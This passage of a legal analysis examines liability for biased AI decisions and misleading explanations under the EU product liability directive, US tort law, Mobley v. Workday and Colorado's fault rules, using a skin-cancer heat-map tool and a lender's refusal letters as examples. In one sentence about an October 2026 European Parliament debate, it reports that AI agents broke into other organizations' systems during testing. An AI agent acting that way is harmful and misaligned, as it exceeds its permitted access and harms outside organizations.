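| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Right spot highlighted | 960 (96%) | 82 (82%) |
| Wrong spot highlighted | 40 (4%) | 18 (18%) |

Overall, the tool highlighted the right spot in 1,042 of 1,100 pictures, or 94.7%. A hospital that saw only this figure would not know about the problem.

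The warning was right in this case, but the heat map highlighted the harmless mole. The model may have reacted to the melanoma, in which case the heat map was wrong. Or the heat map may have been accurate, and the model reacted to the harmless mole and was right by luck. The difference matters under a duty to give true reasons, but much less in product liability, because the model and the heat map are parts of the same product and an error in either could make it unsafe.

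The developer might object that a heat map is information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. In *KRONE* (2021), the CJEU held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it printed a wrong health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours. But under recital 13, software can also cause damage "through its execution", and the tool produces a new heat map each time it runs. If everything that appeared on a screen were just information, the directive would hardly cover diagnostic software. The objection would be stronger for a printed guide to reading heat maps.

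### Whether the tool is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what this patient expected. It considers all the circumstances, including those listed in Article 7, several of which are relevant here.

One factor is how the developer presents the product, including its instructions. If the developer advertised the tool for all patients, people could expect it to be reasonably safe for all of them. Under recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual about lower accuracy on darker skin wouldn't be enough, though it might alert some clinicians. Telling hospitals not to use the tool on dark skin would be a better defense, since it changes the intended use. But the court would still consider reasonably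 foreseeable use, and a busy clinic might well use one tool for everybody.

Another factor is the specific needs of the product's intended users. The developer could argue that these users are clinicians, not patients, but that probably wouldn't help much, because a clinician with dark-skinned patients needs a tool that works on dark skin.

Courts also consider any failure of a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A tool for detecting cancer early seems similar, though its developer could reply that it only helps a doctor detect the cancer.

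Safety rules matter too, such as those for medical devices and, once they apply, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The existence of a better product isn't enough to prove a defect, but if a competitor's tool found the right spot in 95% of pictures of dark skin, the patient could use this as evidence of what is achievable.

None of these factors sets a maximum gap between groups. A tool that highlighted the right spot in 99% of pictures for one group and 97% for the other might be safe enough for both, and one that did so in only 70% of pictures for every group might be defective. The figures by skin color are useful because they show how unsafe the tool was for patients like this one, which the average does not show.

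The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This test is objective, so a developer that never checked its results by skin color would have to show that no such check could have revealed the defect.

### Proving that the defect caused the harm

The patient has to prove that the heat map's misplaced highlight led the clinician to miss the melanoma. The clinician's notes might show which mole he examined and why. If he looked carefully at the melanoma and thought it harmless, the heat map may have made no difference.

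She also has to show that the delay mattered. Suppose that the cancer spreads in 10 of 100 similar patients if doctors treat it at once, and in 40 of 100 if they treat it 14 months later. Of the 40 late-treated patients whose cancer spreads, ten would have had the same outcome anyway. The probability that the delay made the difference for one of them is therefore:

(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

If the delay raised the number only from 10 to 15, the probability would be 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. A US court normally requires a cause to be more likely than not, so 75% would be enough but 33% would not. Many European courts require a higher probability. According to Recital 48, national law "often calls for a high degree of probability", and a German judge normally has to be personally convinced, so even 75% could be too little without a presumption.

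How the patient defines the defect also matters. If she defines it as the tool's poorer performance on dark skin, the developer could reply that the tool sometimes highlights the wrong spot on light skin too. At the error rate for lighter skin, four of the 18 errors on darker skin would have occurred anyway, so the chance that hers was one of the other 14 is 78%. If she instead defines the defect as highlighting the wrong spot too often for a tool that clinicians use on people like her, she doesn't have to prove that her skin color caused this particular error.

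The developer will probably blame the clinician, who should have checked the other moles. Under Article 13, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the defect also contributed to the damage. The patient can therefore claim the full amount from the developer, even if the clinician was careless.

### What the developer has to disclose

A patient rarely has the developer's test results. Under Article 9, if she sues and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it has. Her medical record, the heat map and an expert's view that the map marked the wrong mole might be enough.

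The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting access to documents and hearings, and it can order the developer to present the material in an understandable form. Under recital 42, the developer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying existing evidence. If the developer has 1,100 test pictures and a record of skin color, the court could order it to sort the results into the two columns above.

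The directive does not clearly require a developer to run new tests. A developer that never recorded skin color could answer that it has no data to sort that way. The patient's expert might then have to test the tool, but the directive doesn't guarantee access to it. Article 9 applies to the defendant's evidence, so a patient who sues only the developer has to rely on national law to get the hospital's records.

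### Whether a poor explanation triggers a presumption

The claimant bears the burden of proof, but in some situations the court must presume a defect, causation or both. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. The table shows whether a poor explanation could help the patient in each situation.

| The court presumes | When | Could a poor explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Not directly |
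| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Yes, if the rule requires output that users can interpret |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Only if the explanation is plainly absurd |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Yes, if the explanation is itself the defect |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and what she has to prove is likely | Yes, as a reason why proof is difficult |

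Failing to disclose evidence in court is different from giving a bad explanation beforehand. A developer that gave hospitals misleading heat maps but hands over all its test results has complied with Article 9.

The second route depends on what harm the safety rule is meant to prevent. The patient could cite the AI Act's duty to make output interpretable, once it applies, and argue that it protects patients from misdiagnosis. The developer would reply that the duty concerns transparency, not a particular injury. The recitals support the patient somewhat, because their examples of a relevant breach include a lack of legally required logging, which doesn't directly prevent injuries either. Duties to explain a refused loan, such as those in the GDPR, are not product safety rules, so breaching them would not trigger this presumption.

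An obvious malfunction is a failure such as a bottle exploding in normal use. A heat map that highlighted the wall behind the patient might qualify, but one that highlights the wrong mole looks normal, which is why it misled the clinician.

The last route was written with complex technology in mind, and recital 48 mentions machine learning. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove that it is or explain how the AI system works. Having to explain this would itself count as a difficulty. If the tool's explanations are unreliable, her expert can't use them to show what went wrong, which supports her argument.

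For the other half of the test, she must show that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of her harm, depending on which she has trouble proving. The 18% error rate helps her show this, but the model's opacity doesn't, because an opaque model may be perfectly safe. A poor explanation can therefore help her obtain a presumption, but it isn't enough by itself.

Finland and Sweden may make this easier. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, a firm that defends manufacturers, report that both countries left the word "excessive" out of their draft laws. Ordinary difficulties might then be enough. The directive generally forbids national laws that are stricter or more lenient than its text, so the CJEU may have to decide whether they can omit the word.

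### When and where the directive applies

The directive originally covered products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to products placed on the market after December 8, so the new rules begin with products supplied on December 9. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

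An older tool can still come under the new rules, because it counts as a new product once its developer's update or its own continued learning substantially changes it. A patient harmed by an older tool therefore has reason to find out when the developer last retrained it.

A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product came on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. A patient may not learn for years that software played a part in her diagnosis, so the ten-year limit could matter more than the three-year one.

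EU countries must turn the directive into national law by December 9, and many will be late. In September 2026, Lanphear and colleagues counted three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the first court decisions to clarify when software errors justify compensation. Austria had published a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

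If a member state is late in implementing the directive, claimants there are in a weaker position, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. The United Kingdom does not have to adopt it because it has left the EU, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the old directive.

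### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive for cases that product liability doesn't cover. The proposal dealt with claims based on fault, such as negligence, and left each country to decide which harms to compensate. It could have helped someone refused a loan or a job in countries where the law compensates discrimination.

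It would have let a person with a plausible case ask a court, even before suing for damages, to order disclosure if the developer or deployer of a high-risk system had refused to give her evidence about the system. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

The second step concerned causation. If she proved that the developer had broken the AI Act's rules on training data, and it was reasonably likely that this breach had influenced the model's output, the court would have presumed that it did. She would still have had to prove that the output harmed her. Breaches of the AI Act's transparency rules could also have counted as fault, so a developer might have faced a claim if its system gave deployers results they could not interpret.

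The proposal would have helped only modestly with many discrimination claims, because the EU's equality directives can already shift the burden of proof and don't require fault. It would have added most where those directives don't help, such as when a lender disadvantages older applicants, or where the claimant wants to sue a developer she has never dealt with. Even then, she could have recovered damages only if national law recognized her loss.

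The Commission decided to withdraw the proposal in February 2025. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, attributes the decision to a lack of agreement and to calls for simpler digital rules. Euronews (2025) reported that tech industry representatives argued the revised product liability rules already dealt with the issue. The argument is reasonable for injuries, but recital 24 shows that it is wrong for discrimination.

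Some lawmakers had wanted to go further. A 2024 study for the European Parliament proposed replacing the draft with a regulation on liability for software in general, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The study also discussed combining fault-based liability with strict liability.

### The October 2026 debate

The dispute returned to the European Parliament on October 22, 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. Comparing AI to a phone charger, she said nobody would hesitate to blame the manufacturer if one exploded in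 someone's home.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on another planet. She argued that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, telling the Parliament that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

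Van Sparrentak's example of an exploding charger supports the new product liability directive better than it supports the AI liability directive that the Commission withdrew. An exploding charger injures people or damages property, and the new directive covers both kinds of harm, whether the product is a charger or software. Kokalari's reply has a different weakness, which is that the AI Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, as Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, pointed out in an interview. He also argued that victims still have trouble proving fault and causation.

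Neither side has answered the other's main point. The critics have identified a real gap, but they have not shown how to persuade the governments that blocked the first proposal. A new law written mainly in response to hacking by AI agents could also leave out discrimination.

### Design defects and warnings in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law, and the patient in the diagnostic example would have two main theories. The first is that the tool has a design defect. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many states follow, she has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Courts in some states also consider whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, or use that test instead.

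The patient could propose training the tool on more pictures of dark skin, or having it show no heat map when the highlight is unreliable. The second option is cheap and would have prompted the clinician to examine every mole. The developer would answer that removing heat maps makes the tool less useful to other patients. Her case depends much more on showing a better alternative in the United States than in the EU.

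The patient's other theory is failure to warn. If the developer knew that 18% of highlights on dark skin were wrong, it should have told the people using the tool. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most states apply the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which requires the manufacturer to warn the doctor rather than the patient. The patient then needs evidence that a warning would have changed what the clinician did. If the clinician testifies that he never reads manuals, she may lose on causation. A warning also doesn't necessarily protect the developer, because under the Restatement it is not a substitute for a reasonably safer design.

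The developer could also argue that the clinician's own judgment broke the chain of causation. This defense usually requires that the clinician's conduct was unforeseeable. But developers expect clinicians to rely on highlights, and clinicians in the hospital experiment followed biased predictions even when they saw explanations. The defense would be stronger if the clinician had ignored an obvious tumor or the developer's clear instruction to examine the whole image. How the developer and clinician share the cost is a separate question.

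Federal device law can block the claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't bring state-law claims that would impose different safety requirements on a device that has received full premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Most AI imaging tools reach the market by easier routes, and after *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), patients can bring more state-law claims over devices that took those routes.

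### Whether software is a product in US law

US law does not clearly state that software is a product, as EU law does. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Courts have applied this definition to software in different ways.

The case closest to an automated decision about a person is *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), which the claimant lost. New Jersey judges use a risk score when deciding whom to release before trial. After a man released by a court allegedly murdered her son, a mother sued the foundation that had developed the score. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law because it was not distributed commercially and was neither tangible property nor similar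 to it. The ruling isn't binding precedent, and a developer that sells its scores to lenders could not argue that they aren't distributed commercially.

More recent cases are better for claimants. In 2023, a federal judge in California handling lawsuits alleging that social media harmed children considered each feature of the apps separately and treated some, such as inadequate parental controls, as possible product defects. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot app had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains an early decision by one trial court.

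That distinction could cause problems for claims about explanations, since a written explanation looks much like expression. Two older cases suggest where courts might draw the line. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom hunters became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. Ten years earlier, in *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, the same court upheld a finding that an aviation chart was a defective product. The chart's numbers were correct, but two of its drawings seemed to have the same scale when they did not, which could mislead a pilot about the approach to the airport.

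A heat map is much more like the chart, because it is a technical picture that a professional reads quickly and acts on. A paragraph about someone's credit history is closer to the book, especially if a language model wrote it.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design and failure to warn. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. California's narrower Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other defenses, including those about causation.

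### Negligence and the economic loss rule

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether software is a product. The patient must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Testing on only 100 pictures of dark skin might be careless, and selling the tool for all patients after seeing the 82% result would be harder to defend. A developer that tested thoroughly and fixed the problems it found might defeat a negligence claim even if a patient was still injured.

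The economic loss rule limits a refused borrower's negligence claim as well as a product liability claim, because US courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses in either. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner alleged that the bank had carelessly handled his requests to modify his loans before his home was sold. The California Supreme Court held that the bank owed him no general duty to process the requests carefully, partly because he already had a contract with it. A first-time applicant has no such contract, but she would still be suing over purely financial losses.

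A wrong explanation might fit the exception for negligent misrepresentation. This applies when a business carelessly gives others false information to guide their business transactions, and they reasonably rely on it and lose money. Suppose a lender writes to an applicant that it refused her loan because of her debts, so she pays a penalty to clear one early, but the model had actually lowered her score because she had moved house. She can show a false statement, reliance and a financial loss. The lender would argue that it wrote the letter to comply with the notice rules, not to guide her finances. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act may also bar a negligence claim over what the notice disclosed. She could recover the same money more simply under ECOA, so this claim would mainly be useful to people whom ECOA doesn't protect, such as tenants.

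No court in the United States or the EU appears to have held a developer liable under product liability law for a discriminatory decision. The closest disputes involve devices that work less well for some people. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure blood oxygen, can give misleadingly high readings for people with dark skin. In 2023, a community health center in Oakland, California, sued makers and sellers of pulse oximeters under consumer protection law, asking for changes to how the companies sold them. An injured patient could use similar evidence to show that a device was defective, but a person refused a loan would still have no injury that product liability law compensates.

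## How liability is divided between developer and deployer

In the lender example, the lender sent the 392 wrong letters and owes each of those applicants accurate reasons under ECOA. Suppose it bought the scoring model and the explanation tool from the same developer. The lender's staff can see that the software cites length of employment, but not why. The developer could find and fix the error, but it has never dealt with the applicants.

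Regulation B's definition of a "creditor" includes anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions. If a developer's model decides most cases, an applicant could therefore argue that the developer also owes her an accurate notice. The developer would answer that the lender set the cut-off. No court appears to have held a developer liable for a wrong notice on this theory. In practice, the lender pays the applicant and then tries to recover the money from the developer.

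Claims against developers have gone further in employment, mainly because of one lawsuit.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onward and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Another came from a company where he was already doing a similar job as a contractor.

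Mobley sued Workday in 2023 but did not sue any of the employers. Against Workday he could use the whole pattern of rejections, rather than the single rejection he would have had against any one employer.

Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday, a software vendor, argued that these laws did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She found that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this.

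At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if agents weren't liable either, apparently nobody would be.

Her reasoning doesn't apply to every software company. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because its product plays no part in choosing whom to hire. The same is true of the email service that delivers the rejections. A company that supplies only an explanation tool could be an agent if recruiters read the tool's reasons before they decide, because the tool then helps to determine who gets an interview. If the tool produces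 reasons only after the decision, it resembles the email service.

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported both that theory and the agent theory, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley can ask to revive the intentional discrimination claims if he finds evidence of intent.

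The judge decided that a developer can be liable as an agent. She did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, because at this stage she had to take Mobley's allegations as true.

### The group claims against Workday

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which applicants over 40 have to opt into. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied a lenient test, and its only direct effect was to have other applicants notified. Lin found that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's AI recommendations had a disparate impact on people over 40. When Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, she pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which grades how well an applicant's skills fit a job,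 from "strong" to "low". A Workday spokesperson correctly told KEYT that the ruling relied "on allegations, not evidence".

In June 2026, Lin let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed, even for applicants in other states who applied for jobs outside California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this was because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If that reasoning holds, the law of a developer's home state could protect people wherever its customers hire.

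She also allowed a claim by a cancer survivor with asthma. The woman alleges that the software screened her out using signs of medical leave and treatment, as HR Dive reported. One alleged sign is a gap in employment history (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). Lin dismissed a claim concerning Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, along with one about Workday's own hiring.

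More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that an AI feature scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
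- Two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.
- Recruiters make the decisions, so the court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

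The last argument is the weakest, because most applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses. It would be useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants. The plaintiffs have to prove a disparity, so the missing ages are a serious problem for them. They will also find it hard to establish who was scored. Under a notice plan filed with the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), an administrator checked whether each person had applied to an employer that used the features. But an employer can switch on a feature without it scoring every application.

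*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites court filings that say about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software. That figure covers the whole platform and doesn't show how many rejections involved AI.

The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, and few could afford to. An appeal could also end the age claims, because two federal appeals courts have held that employees can sue for disparate impact under the age discrimination statute but job applicants can't. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ends (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

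### Kistler v. Eightfold

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, allege that the company creates profiles and scores of job applicants without adequate disclosure, in breach of consumer reporting law (Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Their claim does not raise the question of discrimination. If an applicant's score is a consumer report, the FCRA requires the developer itself to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and to investigate when people dispute them. The employer must get the applicant's written permission before it obtains the report, and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it.

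Under this theory, an applicant could see her score while there was still time to object, and she would not need statistics about other people. But a copy of a score doesn't explain it. The FCRA also lets reporting agencies leave out risk scores and "predictors" when people ask for their files. And a developer could argue that a low score is a prediction, and that a prediction isn't inaccurate just because the applicant would have done the job well.

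Eightfold's best defense may be that it only supplies software and the employer evaluates the applicants. Fannie Mae licensed lenders a program for assessing mortgage applications, and in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) the Ninth Circuit held that this did not make it a consumer reporting agency, because its purpose was not to furnish reports to others. But Fannie Mae buys mortgages, and the program showed lenders which ones it would accept. A company whose main product is the score is easier to describe as selling reports.

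### Colorado's rules on fault

Neither lawsuit shows how a developer and a deployer would share the damages if both were liable. Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 addresses this for decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. When someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination laws over a decision that an automated system materially influenced, the court must divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault.

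The act contains no duty of reasonable care, although Mills writes that it imposes a "reasonable care" standard on both developers and deployers. Colorado's 2024 law would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the new act dropped this requirement, as Morrison Foerster notes. A claimant therefore still has to prove a breach of existing discrimination law before the act affects who pays.

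Suppose a Colorado court finds that the lender's model unlawfully disadvantaged group B by penalizing recent house moves, and sets damages at $500,000. The developer built the model, along with an explanation tool that rarely named length of residence for group B. The lender relied on those explanations to check for bias and never compared approval rates. If the court finds the developer 60% at fault and the lender 40%, they pay:

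Developer: 0.60 × $500,000 = $300,000

Lender: 0.40 × $500,000 = $200,000

If the developer is bankrupt, the applicants may get only the lender's $200,000. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full $500,000 from the lender, which would then have to pursue the developer. The act creates no new joint and several liability but leaves any existing liability of that kind in place. In Colorado, a defendant in an ordinary injury case generally pays only its own share. It is less clear whether that rule applies to claims under a discrimination statute.

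Different facts would change the split. The act gives no formula, so the percentages in the second and third rows are only illustrations:

| Facts | Developer pays | Lender pays |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $300,000 (60%) | $200,000 (40%) |
| The developer had warned that explanations were unreliable for group B | $175,000 (35%) | $325,000 (65%) |
| The developer knew this and did not disclose it | $400,000 (80%) | $100,000 (20%) |
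| The lender used the model for a purpose the developer never intended or offered | $0 | $500,000 (100%) |

A warning about the explanations would help the developer because the lender could no longer claim that it trusted them. The developer would still have some liability, since the warning wouldn't disclose a proxy in the model.

If a developer knew of the problem and didn't tell deployers, that would count heavily against it, because the act requires developers to disclose a system's known limitations and risks to deployers. A developer that never tested its explanations by group has no known limitation to disclose, which gives developers a reason not to test. The claimant's lawyer could still argue that failing to test is itself a fault, and complying with the act is no defense to a discrimination claim.

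For the last row, suppose the developer sold the model for car loans and the lender used it to choose tenants for a building it owns. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the manual mentioned only car loans but a salesperson had promoted the model to landlords, the developer could still be liable.

The act does not define fault, which could make fault hard to divide in disparate impact cases. A company can be liable for disparate impact without having been careless, so a court may have to divide fault between two companies that both behaved reasonably.

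The split also covers only discrimination. If the lender's refusals were lawful and only its letters were wrong, section 6-1-1707 would not apply.

### When a deployer becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and a deployer can take on the developer's role without meaning to. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

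- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants would be an example.

A modification is substantial if the original developer did not plan for it when assessing the system's conformity, and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Choosing a different cut-off within the range the instructions allow would probably not qualify. Retraining the model on the lender's own records might qualify, and so might replacing the developer's explanation tool with a less reliable one, since the system could then fail the requirement that deployers be able to interpret its output.

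The new provider must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, training data and technical documentation, and can be fined for breaching them. The original developer stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. These rules are among those postponed to December 2, 2027.

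Article 25 also requires a provider to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. A company that sells explanation software for a high-risk credit model would have to sign one. But suppliers of free, open-source tools, such as the standard versions of LIME and SHAP, are exempt. A developer that uses those tools has to check their accuracy and has no right to the suppliers' help in doing so.

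Applicants can claim compensation under the GDPR but not under the AI Act, which therefore doesn't divide damages. Under the GDPR, if two organizations are both responsible for the same unlawful processing, the applicant can claim all of her damages from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. An applicant who receives a wrong explanation can therefore still recover in full if one of them is bankrupt, which she might not be able to do in Colorado.

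### Contracts, secrets and insurance

Contracts often determine who ultimately bears the cost. Many software suppliers limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the past year. If the lender pays $60,000 a year and the wrong letters cost it $300,000, the lender would bear $240,000 under such a clause, even if the developer caused every error. A supplier with more bargaining power might also require the customer to indemnify it, which means reimbursing the supplier for any claims.

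Colorado's act voids a contract clause that shifts a party's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions to the other party. In the basic example, the developer could not use a contract to pass its $300,000 to the lender. The ban does not apply to a developer that gave the required documentation and whose customer used the system in a way the developer never intended or offered. It also does not extend to federal notice duties, so the lender can still negotiate a clause that makes the developer pay for wrong letters.

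A developer's secrecy can leave a deployer liable for errors it can't investigate. Colorado lets a developer withhold trade secrets from the deployer if the developer discloses that it is doing so. ECOA makes no exception for a lender whose developer withholds information. A lender that signs a contract without securing access to the model, or at least to test results for its explanations, may be unable to meet its duties under ECOA.

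Claimants may also be unable to get a developer's bias-testing data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to disclose its data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she held the data was protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's attorneys had curated it and used the results. A few weeks later, Workday told the press that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Workday can lawfully withhold the privileged data, but this leaves applicants and customers unable to use that testing to check its statement.

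Insurance spreads the cost further. Employers commonly insure against discrimination claims by workers and job applicants, and software companies insure against losses caused by errors in their products. Colorado's ban on indemnities doesn't apply to insurance, so the developer could claim its $300,000 from an insurer. Insurers generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and California law forbids them to cover willful acts. A developer that knew about group B's explanations and stayed silent could therefore be assigned the largest share of fault and have the least insurance to cover it.

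### Who should bear more of the liability

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For a flaw in a widely used model, that is usually the developer, which can correct the model once for all its customers. Each customer would have to discover the flaw separately, often from too few decisions to see a pattern. Lin's hypothetical about the historically Black colleges also supports this on grounds of fairness, because it is hard to blame an employer for a hidden filter it didn't know about.

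Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute. This argument has some force when customers choose the features, settings and cut-offs. The legal tests for justifying a disparate impact depend on whether a criterion is necessary for a particular job at a particular company, which a developer can't know. Deployers also decide whether to use the software, and if they could blame the developer for everything, they would have little reason to test what they buy. An attorney quoted by Sellers advises employers to vet suppliers even if those suppliers advertise their products as free of bias, because the employer will be liable for the suppliers' mistakes.

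Liability for inaccurate explanations might also lead developers to stop supplying explanations, leaving their customers to rely on free tools. That risk is smaller in lending, because lenders need reasons for their refusal letters and would look for another supplier if a developer stopped providing them.

The case for developer liability is stronger for wrong explanations than for biased decisions. A lender's choices, such as its cut-off, can cause a gap in approval rates, but the lender has little influence over whether a purchased surrogate reproduces the model's reasons correctly. Applicants are still better off if they can claim from the lender, because they know who it is and it must send them the letter. The GDPR's arrangement addresses both points by letting the applicant recover full compensation from either company, after which the two settle their shares. This would work badly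 for a small landlord who pays first and then has to sue a large software company, unless the law also stops the company from using its contract to avoid paying its share.

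## Testing explanations across groups, and what the results do in court

Someone must show that an explanation is wrong before anyone can argue about who pays for it. In the lender example, auditors found that 5% of refusal letters to group A and 20% of those to group B gave the wrong main reason. Producing figures like these takes several steps, and the other side can attack a weakness in any of them in court.

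### Auditing the refusal letters

The auditor should first choose the groups to compare, before she sees any results, because anyone who compares enough groups will eventually find a difference by chance. She then finds out who belongs to each group. Outside mortgage lending, she usually has to infer race from names and addresses.

She then draws a random sample of refusals from each group and uses the letters the lender sent, because a loan officer may have changed the software's reasons.

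The central step is to check whether the stated reason affected the score. Suppose a rejection letter cites length of employment as the main reason, and the applicant scored 40. The auditor replaces her length of employment with a value typical of people who only just passed, keeps everything else the same, and rescores the application. The score rises to 41. When the auditor changes only her length of residence in the same way, the score rises to 52, so the letter gave the wrong main reason.

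Sometimes either of two factors would have been enough for a refusal, so testers have to change both at once to see whether the decision changes. The altered applications also have to be realistic, because testers learn little about how the model treats real applicants from an application that gives a 22-year-old 15 years in one job.

The auditor can run the check in reverse with the noise test that Dai and colleagues used, which alters every factor except those named in the letter:

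Prediction gap = average of |h(x) − h(x̃)|

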